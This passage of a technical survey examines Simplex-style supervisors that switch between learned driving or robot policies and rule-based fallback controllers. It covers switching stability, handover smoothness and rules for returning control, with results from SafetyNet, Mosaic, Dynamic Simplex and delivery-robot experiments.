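This calculation also assumes that the learned policy is stable by itself, which may not have been proven. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) explains that the theory also covers systems with unstable parts, which can be in control most of the time. Suppose the energy grows at a rate of 0.05 under the learned policy and shrinks at a rate of 0.2 under the fallback. Ignoring the effect of the switches themselves, the learned policy could drive up to 80 percent of the time without the energy growing overall.

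A Simplex supervisor with a correct recoverable region has another protection against runaway growth. In the example, suppose A₁ is the fallback and the supervisor switches to it before V₁ exceeds some limit. V₁ shrinks whenever A₁ is active, so it stays within the limit however often the supervisor switches, though the robot may still weave or chatter within that limit. A supervisor that switches based only on planner scores or on how many networks favor an action has no such limit, so the time between switches matters more.

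### What can go wrong in a single switch

Suppose the learned policy is steering a car round a bend with a radius of 50 m at 15 m/s when a fallback that brakes in a straight line takes over. Braking at 6 m/s², the car stops after 18.75 m, about 3.5 m to the side of its original course, which is roughly the width of a lane. A fallback that follows the bend while braking avoids this, but the tires must then provide 4.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration as well as 6 m/s² of braking. The vector sum is 7.5 m/s², close to the 8 m/s² of the strongest brakes in the worked example. A recoverable region calculated for a straight road therefore doesn't apply in the bend.

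The fallback's internal memory may also be out of date. Many speed controllers add up past errors to correct small, persistent ones, for example on a hill. Suppose such a controller has a target speed of 17 m/s and runs in the background for ten seconds while the learned policy follows slower traffic at 15 m/s. Its commands to speed up have no effect, so its accumulated error grows to 20 m, a buildup known as windup. If it adds 0.1 m/s² of acceleration per meter of accumulated error, it takes over with an unwanted push of 2 m/s². A braking command of 6 m/s² then starts out as only 4 m/s², the wet-road value for which the worked example required 37 m instead of 27 m. Even with the target speed set to zero, the push takes more than a second to disappear.

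*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that inertia and delays can also mean the fallback receives the vehicle at a speed it can't handle. Nesti and colleagues addressed this by slowing a small rover in stages. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safety layer limits its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and commands a stop only in the innermost zone. The team had to set these zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. When they drove the rover straight at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, it stopped in time.

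The learned policy can also take over a vehicle at a speed it wasn't trained on. Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack that doubled their network's speed commands, which normally stayed below 1 m/s. At up to 2 m/s, the rover weaved so much that it repeatedly triggered the speed limits near the walls, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training.

### Making the handover smoother

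Bumpless transfer prevents the jump in the command. Before the switch, software sets the incoming controller's memory so that its first output matches the current command. The controller then moves gradually to the command it would otherwise give. Software can do this by continually correcting the inactive controller's accumulated error, using the difference between its output and the command the vehicle actually receives. This correction also prevents windup. According to *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, a good scheme of this kind usually makes limits on the switching frequency unnecessary in process control. In Hespanha and Morse's system, all the controllers share one integrator, which adds up their output over time, so a switch changes only how fast the command is moving and never makes it jump.

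But a safety takeover often has to be abrupt. If the car in the worked example takes half a second to change from accelerating at 1 m/s² to braking at 6 m/s², it needs 23.1 m to stop instead of 18.75 m, so the supervisor would have to take over more than 4 m earlier. Bumpless transfer is therefore better suited to returning control to the learned policy, when there is time for a gradual change.

Smooth commands don't guarantee stability. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* shows that a system that switches between stable subsystems can be unstable, even if the subsystems' dynamics agree at the switching boundary.

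Running both controllers in parallel keeps a current fallback command ready. On their other test system, an inverted pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculate the fallback's command every 4 milliseconds, whichever controller is in control, and the supervisor selects which command goes to the motor. Their fallback multiplies the current error by fixed numbers and stores nothing, so it can't wind up. A fallback that stored past errors would need the correction described above, because running in parallel lets them accumulate.

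A fallback that plans trajectories can start each new plan from the vehicle's current position, heading and speed. Pek's fail-safe trajectories do this by branching off from the trajectory the car is already following. The plan can also start from the current acceleration and steering angle and limit how fast they change, but the car then takes a longer distance to stop.

Blending replaces the switch with a weighted average of the two commands, and the fallback's weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the car approaches the boundary. For the car that was chattering, the blended acceleration is (1 − σ)·1 − σ·6, which is zero at σ = 1/7, so the car holds a steady speed instead of braking every seventh step. Jäger and colleagues caution that a blend can settle into states neither controller was designed for, that conflicting commands can cancel out, and that a blend is hard to prove safe.

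Averaging two safe trajectories can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a 2 m wide obstacle is in the path of a car of the same width. The learned policy plans to pass with the car's center 2.5 m to the left of the obstacle's center, and the fallback plans to pass 2.5 m to the right. Either plan leaves half a meter of clearance. An equal blend sends the car into the middle of the obstacle, and the car still hits it under any blend that gives each plan a weight of more than 10 percent. Averaging is less risky when both plans pass on the same side, or when both just brake in a straight line. In general, the supervisor has to check the blended trajectory as a new plan.

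### A fixed dwell time on a delivery robot

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies a dwell time to a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 m of its path, as on a 2 m wide sidewalk. The learned policy can drive at up to 1 m/s. The fallback steers towards a point on the path 1 m ahead and is limited to 0.5 m/s.

Their design requires the fallback to be stable in a known region of states, and the supervisor to have access to the assumptions behind that region. The supervisor must take over while the robot is still in the part of that region that also meets the safety limit. It may return control to the learned policy only when the robot is back in that part and a dwell time has passed since the takeover. They stress that stability alone isn't enough, because a robot can follow its path stably and still hit something as it swings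 from side to side.

The team found the region by simulating the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, almost 1.2 million runs. From states inside the region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from its path. They reduced this limit by 0.05 m, the farthest the robot can travel between two checks. The slowest recovery in the region took 12.45 seconds, which they used as the dwell time. The dwell time is therefore the worst result in a large sample of simulations and doesn't come from the dwell-time theorem.

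They then drove the robot around a simulated track with square corners 30 times with each controller. They also tested a learned policy whose training they had deliberately stopped early.

| Controller | Average speed | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Learned policy alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Learned policy with supervisor and fallback | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
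| Undertrained policy alone | 0.805 m/s | 2.753 m |
| Undertrained policy with supervisor and fallback | 0.500 m/s | 0.936 m |

The combined systems stayed within the 1 m limit but were hardly faster than the fallback alone. After a takeover at a corner, the fallback drove for 12.45 seconds at 0.5 m/s. This covered 6.2 m, most of the way to the next corner, because the straight sections were only 7.5 or 10 m long. On a gently curving track, where the supervisor rarely had to intervene, the learned policy lost almost no speed.

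Both combined systems also deviated by more than the predicted 0.681 m. The team attribute the 0.936 m deviation to the sharp corners, which created situations that their simulated paths hadn't covered. In their 2026 design, they dropped the fixed dwell time and made the switch back depend on the robot's state.

### Harm measured in experiments

Some experiments have recorded harm that occurred only with switching. Musau and colleagues' gap follower crashed in more runs with switching than without it, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the switch from the effect of the fallback's low speed.

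Jäger and colleagues' 2026 tests on a real robot offer a closer comparison. With a supervisor that looked ten control periods ahead, the robot violated its 1 m limit three times, all in the setup with two fallbacks. That setup had 43 interventions, while the setups with one fallback had 86 in total and no violations. If the number of fallbacks made no difference, all three violations would fall in the two-fallback setup only about once in 28 times. The largest deviation was 1.11 m, slightly over the limit.

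The violations occurred when the supervisor switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. The supervisor had approved the switch using a model without wheel slip or actuator delays, and the real robot needed more room under the faster fallback than the model predicted. Chattering wasn't the cause, because the design limits the number of switches between fallbacks by allowing only changes to a faster one. When the supervisor checked fifteen periods ahead, the robot stayed within 0.58 m of its path in all 24 interventions with two fallbacks.

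## When may the learned policy have control back?

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the learned policy never gets control back. That was tolerable for a factory upgrade, where engineers could repair the faulty program and reinstall it. In a car, the same rule would leave the slower fallback controller driving for the rest of the trip after a single doubtful command.

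Hobbs and colleagues divide supervisors that return control into latched and unlatched ones. An unlatched supervisor returns control as soon as the takeover condition no longer holds. A latched supervisor keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the vehicle reaching a particular configuration, or a human operator assessing the problem. Their example is Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s out of dives when the pilot doesn't react and holds the recovery maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

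In the Black-Box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues, the learned policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the usual check, so the design needs no separate return condition. However, this rule does not prevent chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers, when the policy keeps driving toward the limit of what the check allows.

### A gap between takeover and return

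The usual remedy for chattering is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the absence of the takeover condition. The chattering car in the previous section was travelling at about 20 m/s and used one threshold for both switches, and its fallback braked 1.4 times a second. If the supervisor instead returns control only when the gap is 12 m longer than the takeover threshold, the car settles into a cycle in which the fallback brakes for about half a second and the policy then drives for three seconds.

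Hysteresis makes the interruptions rarer but longer, and the car's speed now swings by 3 m/s. It doesn't stop the policy from drifting back to the boundary every time, so the fallback still drives a seventh of the time because its braking has to cancel the same acceleration as before.

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture uses two conditions. Takeover(x, u) is the earlier takeover condition for command u in state x. Return(x) depends only on the state. At each time step, the supervisor applies these rules:

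- If the learned policy was in charge and Takeover(x, u_des) is true, the fallback takes over.
- If the fallback was in charge and Return(x) is true, the learned policy gets control back.
- Otherwise, the same controller continues.

The two conditions must never be true together:

Return(x) ⇒ not Takeover(x, u), for every state x and command u.

Without this requirement, the supervisor could return control and have to take it away again at the next step. More importantly, the requirement ensures that the policy's first command is recoverable. That command gets no takeover check of its own, because the rules test only the return condition in the step when control returns.

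Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control. In the simpler one, the supervisor returns control when the current state is farther than some distance ε from the nearest state in which the policy would trigger a takeover. Alternatively, the supervisor simulates the learned policy driving the vehicle for T time steps and returns control only if the takeover condition stays false throughout.

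For the chattering car, simulating five seconds ahead has about the same effect as a 20 m margin. If the policy would now hold a steady speed, the simulation rule would return control to it almost at once, whereas the margin rule would delay the return. On a road, however, the simulation would also have to predict what other drivers do in those five seconds.

Phan and colleagues used the margin for a rover, and the simulation for an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas. They found that the exact values of ε and T made little difference. They also retrained the policy while the fallback was in control, to make it less likely to repeat its mistake.

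They state that the choice of return condition does not affect safety, because the supervisor resumes checking every command after a return. If the simulation was wrong about the next five seconds, the result is another takeover rather than a crash.

This argument relies on the requirement above and on the assumptions behind the takeover guarantee: a correct recoverable region, accurate knowledge of the state, and a fallback that is ready to act. If these hold only approximately, the return rule does affect safety, because each return can lead to another takeover that might fail. Suppose one takeover in 1,000 goes wrong, perhaps because the road is slippery. A supervisor that never returns control makes at most one takeover per trip, while one that returns control ten times may make eleven, for a total risk of about 1.1 percent.

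### Assuming the worst about the learned policy

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a return rule that doesn't require simulating the policy. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which adapts the framework to a common robot operating system, describes Phan and colleagues' rule as a later alternative.

The SOTER supervisor runs once every Δ seconds. It uses a set of safe states, within which the fallback can keep the robot indefinitely, and a smaller "safer" set inside that one. When the learned policy is in control, the supervisor switches to the fallback if some sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. It returns control to the learned policy once the robot is in the safer set. Engineers must choose the safer set so that a robot starting there cannot leave the safe set within 2Δ under any controller.

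The factor of two allows for the interval between checks. If the policy misbehaves immediately after one check, the supervisor detects it at the next check, Δ later, and the fallback still has another Δ to act. The rule also ensures that the policy keeps control for at least one interval each time control returns to it.

SOTER also requires that, from every safe state, the fallback eventually bring the robot into the safer set and keep it there for at least Δ, so that the supervisor can detect this. This requirement guarantees that the learned policy will get control back. The safety proof doesn't need it.

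A longer Δ makes the system more cautious. For the car in the worked example, raising Δ from 0.2 s to 0.5 s increases the takeover distance from 27 m to 40 m, so the fallback drives more. Desai and colleagues warn that a short interval combined with a large safer set brings the two boundaries close together and can increase switching.

For obstacle avoidance in their own drones, they chose the largest safer set that the rule allows. It contains exactly the states in which the takeover condition is false, so the supervisor had no hysteresis. A second supervisor, for the battery, had a lot of hysteresis, because it ordered a landing when the remaining charge might soon be too low to land safely but returned control only when the battery was more than 85 percent charged.

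Luo and colleagues criticize SOTER's rule as too conservative because it requires safety under every possible command. But in Desai and colleagues' simulated flights, the main controllers had control more than 96 percent of the time. The obstacles were stationary and known in advance, though, and this worst-case requirement would be much harder to satisfy in traffic. Takeovers can also fail. In all 34 crashes during these flights, the supervisor had signaled a takeover, but the computer didn't run the fallback in time.

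### Waiting for a set time or for a safe state

The simplest latched rule keeps the fallback in control for a minimum period, such as the 12.45 seconds used on the delivery robot from 2025. Jäger and colleagues say this wait is one reason the combined system was slow. They suggest requiring only an average time between switches, but say this would need stricter monitoring. A fixed period also keeps the fallback in control for as long after a false alarm as after a real one.

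In their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues return control when the robot's distance from the path and heading error fall within a small ellipse around zero, throughout which they have verified that the fallback is stable. In simulations with injected faults, recoveries averaged 2.3 to 2.8 seconds, depending on the fallbacks used, and never took more than 4.45 seconds. On the real robot, a jump in the planned path caused a false alarm that lasted one control period (0.05 seconds). Some of the improvement over 12.45 seconds comes from faster fallbacks, which aim for 1 or 1.5 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s.

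They also tested the rule with a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. In three runs on an outdoor track, the fallback took over once per run on average and kept control for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting takeovers at the start and end of the route.

A rule based on the state doesn't limit how long the learned policy may have to wait, though. Recovery was harder on tight bends, and on a circle with a radius of 1.1 m, the real robot once stayed under a fallback for 62.6 seconds.

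Jäger and colleagues can add hysteresis by shrinking the ellipse, so that the supervisor returns control only when the energy-like function V is below α times its value at the edge. They compared α = 0.8, 0.9 and 1 in a realistic simulator and found no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed from its path. They therefore question whether hysteresis is necessary here. But the full ellipse already lies well inside the takeover boundary, and α = 0.8 makes it only 11 percent smaller in each direction. They didn't test a rule without hysteresis, so the comparison shows only that a little more adds nothing to a rule that already has plenty.

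They also argue that switching inside the ellipse cannot cause instability, because V is a common energy function there. V is known to shrink under the fallback, but nobody has shown that it shrinks under the learned policy. The robot's safety therefore still depends on the takeover check after the learned policy gets control back.

A supervisor can require a state condition to hold for a short time before it switches controllers. *ELEVATE* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm that switches between controllers for walking, leaning against a wall and reaching. After the robot climbs down from the wall, the walking controller can resume only after 0.3 continuous seconds in which the body is tilted by no more than 0.20 radians and every joint is moving slower than 1 radian per second. Other switches require their conditions to hold for 0.5 or 1 second.

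Such a holding time effectively filters out random sensor noise. If each reading at the threshold is equally likely to be good or bad, the chance that ten in a row are good is one in 1,024. As discussed earlier, a similar filter on takeovers uses up braking distance, but a filter on returns loses only a little time, because the fallback drives while the supervisor waits.

### Planning the return

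Luo and colleagues use this difference in *Dynamic Simplex*. Their supervisor decides on takeovers quickly and on returns slowly. It evaluates a switch when conditions such as the road type, weather, traffic density or state of a sensor change.

For a takeover, the supervisor relies on the network mentioned earlier, which estimates each controller's speed and collision risk. Luo and colleagues trained it on 111,800 short simulated drives with each controller. They assume a real vehicle would also have a verified takeover condition, but they didn't use one in their tests.

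The supervisor uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide whether to return control to the learned policy. It simulates 500 possible futures over the next three sections of road, with changing weather, traffic and sensor faults, and runs more simulations for the choices that look promising. It then selects the controller with the best expected result. This takes 0.94 seconds on average. In that time, the car in the worked example would cover half of its takeover distance.

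The planner also subtracts a penalty for frequent switching:

penalty = 0.5 × (switches so far) / (most switches possible in the planning period)

The first switch carries no penalty. If six switches are possible, the third carries a penalty of 0.25, the same as a 25-percentage-point increase in collision risk. The penalty applies only to decisions about returning control to the learned policy, because penalizing takeovers by the fallback controller could prevent one that the car needs.

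Fixed rules restrict returns further. The supervisor may return control on main roads, overpasses and freeways, but not at intersections, in roundabouts or during lane changes. It may also adjust the car's speed before a switch. The inactive controller stays off to save computing power, so it has to warm up before it can drive. The delay does little harm before a return, but keeping the controller off is a questionable choice for takeovers.

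Luo and colleagues tested the system in CARLA and show results for four tracks, with 30 runs per controller on each. The learned policy steers from camera images, and the fallback is an autopilot that receives some information directly from the simulator. They also tested a supervisor that never returns control and a short-sighted one that uses the quick takeover comparison both to switch to the fallback and to switch back. The table gives median travel times in seconds, with the number of unfinished runs in brackets.

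| Track | Learned policy alone | Fallback alone | No return | Short-sighted return | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, downtown | none finished | 253 (0) | 251 (0) | 129 (2) | 152 (1) |
| 2, suburb | 92 (1) | none finished | none finished | 108 (0) | 111 (0) |
| 3, freeway | 291 (1) | 607 (0) | 565 (1) | 427 (1) | 362 (0) |
| 4, tunnel and city | 85 (0) | 186 (0) | 146 (0) | 117 (0) | 106 (0) |

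The car was much faster under both supervisors that returned control than under the one that didn't. With planning, it was faster than with the short-sighted rule on tracks 3 and 4, but slower on tracks 1 and 2. The difference in unfinished runs, one against three out of 120, is too small to mean much.

The benefit of planning is clearer in tests with a blocked camera. The next table compares the average number of returns per run, with the short-sighted rule first and the planner second.

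| Track | No fault | Camera blocked permanently | Camera blocked intermittently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 → 2.4 | 4.6 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 2.2 | 1.5 → 1.8 |
| 3 | 4.7 → 3.0 | 5.5 → 4.2 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 3.2 | 2.2 → 3.3 |
| Unfinished runs out of 120 | 3 → 1 | 33 → 6 | 21 → 3 |

Without faults, the planner returned control less often on every track. It returned control more often on tracks 2 and 4 when the camera was permanently blocked, and on all four tracks when the blockages were intermittent. It still left far fewer runs unfinished with either kind of blockage, so the timing of the returns seems to matter more than their number. The counts aren't fully comparable, because a run that ends early has less time for switching.

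The planner was sometimes slower in these tests. With intermittent blockages, its median time on the freeway was 471 seconds, compared with 394 for the short-sighted rule. For track 4, Luo and colleagues report the same median times in all three conditions, to a hundredth of a second. The number of returns changed between conditions, so those times may be a mistake.

Track 2 shows the limits of a good return rule. With the camera permanently blocked, the learned policy alone failed to finish five of 30 runs, compared with six for the planner and 15 for the short-sighted rule. The fallback never finished this track even without faults, so handing over to it was not safe.

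Increasing the number of simulated futures from 500 to 2,000 reduced the average number of switches per run from 5.4 to 3.3 but raised the average travel time from 197 to 231 seconds. With 2,000 futures, the planner needed three seconds per decision.

Luo and colleagues also removed the fixed rules. This made little difference on three of the tracks, but on the freeway the car with the planner failed to finish four of 30 runs, whereas it had finished all of them with the rules. They suspect that switching at high speed without slowing down first made the car unstable. If so, the result supports the speed adjustment more than the ban on returning control to the learned policy at intersections.

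The planner also had an advantage a real car would lack, because its models of weather, traffic and faults came from the same simulator as the test. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify their data-driven approach.

### When the rule is too strict

A strict return rule keeps the car under a fallback that may be slow or unable to finish the journey. When the learned policy never got control back, the freeway trip was 56 percent longer than with planned returns, and the car never reached its destination on the suburban track.

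Even a rule that lets the learned policy regain control can leave the car stuck. Suppose the fallback has stopped the car 2 m behind a broken-down van, and the supervisor returns control only when the gap is 5 m longer than the takeover distance. At a standstill, the takeover distance in the worked example is only about 0.2 m, so a supervisor without the 5 m margin would let the learned policy try to drive around the van. With the margin, the gap must be about 5.2 m, so the car waits until someone moves the van.

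Engineers would find this problem at the design stage if they applied SOTER's requirement that the fallback must always reach the safer set, because a fallback that can only brake doesn't meet it. They could reduce the margin at low speeds, let the fallback slowly back the car away, or have a human operator release the car. Phan and colleagues point out that with a good return rule the fallback can be simpler, because it no longer has to complete the mission. But it must still be able to bring the vehicle to a state from which the learned policy may continue.

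## How well does switching work in cars?

Switching has cut collisions sharply in simulation, but few published results come from public roads. In one of the earliest road tests, Vitelli and colleagues let their learned planner drive through downtown San Francisco in 2021, with SafetyNet's rule-based fallback set to replace any plan that failed its checks.

### SafetyNet on the road

SafetyNet's supervisor first checks whether the car can physically follow a plan. It limits acceleration, jerk, and how sharply and suddenly the car may turn. The team found these limits by testing the real vehicle, then tightened some of them for comfort. The supervisor also rejects plans that break traffic rules, for example by running a red light, ignoring another driver's right of way, or leaving the road. Finally, it compares the plan with the predicted positions of other road users and rejects it if the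 car would overlap with any of them or get too close to the vehicle ahead.

When the network's plan fails the safety checks, the fallback considers its own candidate plans that pass the same checks and executes the one closest to the network's plan. For example, if the network plans to follow a bus a little too closely, the fallback may follow from slightly further back instead of making an emergency stop. However, the closest safe plan often only just passes the checks. The network drives again as soon as one of its plans passes, so there is no separate condition for switching back.

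Vitelli and colleagues first tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving that they had kept out of the training data. The other road users could slow down to avoid the car but otherwise followed their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With the fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
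| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

The network alone had a collision every 11 miles, compared with one every 217 miles with the fallback. These figures aren't comparable with crash statistics, because Vitelli and colleagues also counted a collision when the car came within 5 cm of an obstacle, another road user or the edge of the road. Passive driving, in which the car was behind the human driver's recorded position and more than 5 m/s slower, became more common because the fallback drives more cautiously.

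The drop in uncomfortable braking shows that switching doesn't have to make a ride rougher. The network often braked abruptly when it drove without the supervisor, which rejected plans with too much jerk.

The fallback also kept collisions close to zero when the team had trained the network on less than 50 hours of driving. Without the fallback, such networks were unstable and sometimes didn't move the car at all. More training data improved the network, but its collision rate fell slowly. A fallback therefore lets a developer put an immature planner on the road much earlier, though the fallback may then drive the car much of the time.

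In one simulated failure, the network had steered the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. The supervisor allowed this because it had no rule about distance to lane boundaries. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance to the side. Vitelli and colleagues also attribute the failure to the supervisor not fully allowing for errors in its predictions. Those predictions ruled out the change of speed, so the supervisor had let the car approach the edge of the recoverable region or even leave the region.

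In San Francisco, SafetyNet drove more than 150 miles with human safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback was in control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that the network can drive safely more than 90 percent of the time, but the 7.9 percent depends on the supervisor's decisions, so it includes any needless takeovers and leaves out any dangers the supervisor missed. The paper doesn't report how often the safety drivers had to intervene.

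Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) presented Simplex-Drive in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*. Their design is closer to the original Simplex architecture, and it pairs a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback that avoids any velocity that would lead to a collision. They proved the design correct and tested it on simulated lane changes in dense traffic. They report that the car always stayed safe and lost no performance.

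### Two planners behind one check

SafetyNet's results don't show how much the checks and the fallback each contributed, because the team tested them together. Le Large and colleagues measured the contributions of the main parts of *Mosaic* separately. *Mosaic* combines the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with the learned planner FlowDrive.

Both planners originally had the same safety check. If the planner predicted an at-fault collision within two seconds and the car was driving slower than 5 m/s, it braked at 4.05 m/s². Mosaic replaces this with a shared check that works at every speed and an emergency stop at 8 m/s². The new check still looks two seconds ahead and assumes that other road users keep their present speed and direction.

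The stronger braking makes two seconds' warning enough at higher speeds. A car at speed v covers 2v in two seconds and needs v²/(2a) to stop at deceleration a, so it can stop for a stationary obstacle if v is at most 4a. Ignoring delays, that limit is 16 m/s for the original brakes and 32 m/s for Mosaic's. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, Mosaic's check would also come too late above 16 m/s.

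Mosaic then scores the plans that pass:

score = collision × road × direction × progress gate × performance

Every factor lies between 0 and 1. The first penalizes overlap with other objects over a longer period than the two-second check, the second penalizes leaving the road, and the third penalizes driving against traffic. The progress gate lowers the score of a plan that covers less than 20 percent of the distance expected at the car's current speed. Performance is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2).

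Suppose plan A makes full progress and is perfectly comfortable, but gets 0.5 for time to collision. Its performance is (7 × 0.5 + 5 + 2)/14 = 0.75. Plan B gets full marks for time to collision and comfort but 0.6 for progress, so its performance is 0.86. If all the other factors are 1, Mosaic picks plan B. If a fifth of plan B's positions were off the road, its score would fall to 0.69 and Mosaic would pick plan A.

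The plans from FlowDrive and PDM-Closed got the same score in 52.6 percent of time steps. When they tie, Mosaic uses FlowDrive's plan by default. PDM-Closed's plan scored higher in 28.8 percent of steps, and FlowDrive's in 18.6 percent. Le Large and colleagues tested the system on 1,118 nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic, then removed one part at a time.

| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenes with a score of zero | Steps with emergency braking |
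|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 | 0.16% |
| FlowDrive with its own check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 | 0.29% |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 | – |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 | 0.14% |
| FlowDrive with Mosaic's check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 | 0.31% |
| Full Mosaic | 94.18 | 16 | 17 | 0.12% |

The car had 40 at-fault collisions without any check and 16 with the full system. The 40 collisions occurred with the planners' own checks also switched off, so the fairer comparison is with the 25 that each planner had in its original form. Mosaic's check reduced this number to 17 for PDM-Closed and 15 for FlowDrive. Using both planners made no further difference to collisions, but it helped the car drive better, and the number of scenes with a score of zero fell from 23 to 17.

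The safety gain therefore comes from the check and the emergency stop, and requires only one planner. Le Large and colleagues changed the speed range and the braking force at the same time, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

They also inspected the 16 remaining collisions. In five scenes, the car started in a collision or immediately before an unavoidable one. Another five involved objects that flickered in and out of the recording or were never there. In two more, the benchmark wrongly counted the car as at fault. The other four were due to the assumption of constant speed and direction and to noise in the recorded positions. The benchmark can therefore show little further improvement in collision avoidance, because an even better supervisor could prevent only a handful of the remaining collisions.

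Both planners failed the check in 197 of 166,806 steps (0.12 percent). PDM-Closed failed in 0.45 percent of steps and FlowDrive in 0.37 percent, so if the failures had been independent, they would have coincided in only about three steps. The two planners therefore provide much less protection than two independent safeguards would, because some scenes are difficult for both and the same check judges both plans.

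### Where switching lost to the better planner

Mosaic did worse than the better of its two planners in four of nuPlan's 14 scene types. It lost the most when following another vehicle, scoring 92.7 against FlowDrive's 95.1, but there were only 15 such scenes. It also lost 1.5 points in lane changes, 0.9 in right turns and 0.3 in high-speed driving. Le Large and colleagues explain that one planner is consistently stronger in these scenes, so each switch to the other lowers the average. Mosaic chooses again at every time step, and they describe no hysteresis or dwell time that would keep it with the stronger planner.

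Switching brought a larger gain on interPlan, the set of 80 difficult scenes. Mosaic scored 54.10, compared with 44.05 for FlowDrive and 42.68 for PDM-Closed. Part of this gain comes from matching the planner to the type of scene. In medium and heavy traffic, PDM-Closed scored about 61 and FlowDrive about 40, but FlowDrive was much better with jaywalkers. A system that always picked the better planner for each type of scene would have scored 49.6.

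Most of the remaining 4.5 points come from the crash sites, where each planner alone scored zero and Mosaic scored 29.8. This may be because one planner can get the car past the point where the other gets stuck. But there were only ten of these scenes, so that score is equivalent to about three perfect drives. Mosaic was slightly worse than the better planner at construction sites, in light traffic and when passing parked vehicles. SAH-Drive reached 64 on interPlan, mainly because its learned planner was much stronger on these scenes.

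The second planner added little computation. Mosaic used 2.0 seconds of computing time for a 15-second scene, or about 13 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.7 seconds for FlowDrive alone.

### A learned policy as the fallback

The rule-based controller can also drive by default, with a learned policy for the scenes it can't handle. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) combined PDM-Closed with a policy trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy learned by driving among copies of itself. Its reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

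At each step, PDM-Closed generates its usual 15 proposals. If any score above zero, the car follows the highest-scoring one. If all score zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, the system switches to the learned policy. It simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and executes the one with the best result.

The team tested this arrangement on 1,000 crowded scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. A drive scores zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The table gives the score and, in brackets, the share of drives with an at-fault collision.

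| Behavior of the other vehicles | Rules alone | Learned policy alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula | 24 (1.7%) | 47 (4.0%) | 48 (0.5%) |
| Copies of the learned policy | 29 (0.9%) | 60 (0.5%) | 59 (0.9%) |
| Mixture of driving styles | 25 (1.1%) | 51 (3.1%) | 57 (1.2%) |
| Replay of the recording | 21 (3.1%) | 39 (21.2%) | 42 (14.6%) |

The rules alone scored poorly mainly because PDM-Closed can't change lanes. In traffic simulated with the car-following formula, PDM-Closed reached the goal in 25 percent of drives, compared with 67 percent for the combined system. On 1,000 randomly selected scenes with the same kind of traffic, the rules alone scored 64, the learned policy 59 and the combination 66. The combination did better than either controller alone in both easy and difficult scenes, although its lead over the better one was often small.

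The combined system also had fewer collisions than the rules alone when the other vehicles used the car-following formula. But in replayed traffic, where other vehicles don't react to the car, the collision rate rose from 3.1 to 14.6 percent, though the car reached its goal far more often. Some of these collisions would not happen on a road, because a human driver would brake for a car that cut in.

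This arrangement gives the learned policy control when the rules find nothing acceptable. Sometimes the car is merely stuck behind a parked van, but sometimes a collision is close. Even then, the system executes the best of the learned policy's eight actions, even if the simulation predicts that all eight will end badly. An emergency stop like Mosaic's could back up the learned policy, but it would need a rule to distinguish being stuck from being in danger.

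On nuPlan, the combination scored 92.5, barely above the rules alone at 92.1. On interPlan, it scored 43.2, compared with 41.7 for the rules and 42.1 for the learned policy. The nuPlan simulator was too slow for the one-second simulations, so the system took the policy's most likely action in both tests, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

### A supervisor that never switched

A better score with a supervisor doesn't prove that the switching caused the improvement. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex supervisor with LMDrive, a model that drives from sensor data and written instructions such as "turn left". They mainly studied how to write better instructions, and the supervisor was an additional experiment.

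The supervisor checked for two problems. One was a planned path that didn't match the instruction, such as one that bent less than 20 degrees left shortly before a left turn. The other was a car that barely moved for 1.5 seconds even though the model was pressing the accelerator. In either case, a rule-based autopilot was to take over for at least a second. While the model was driving, the software around the supervisor also capped steering at 80 percent and the accelerator at 90 percent of their full range.

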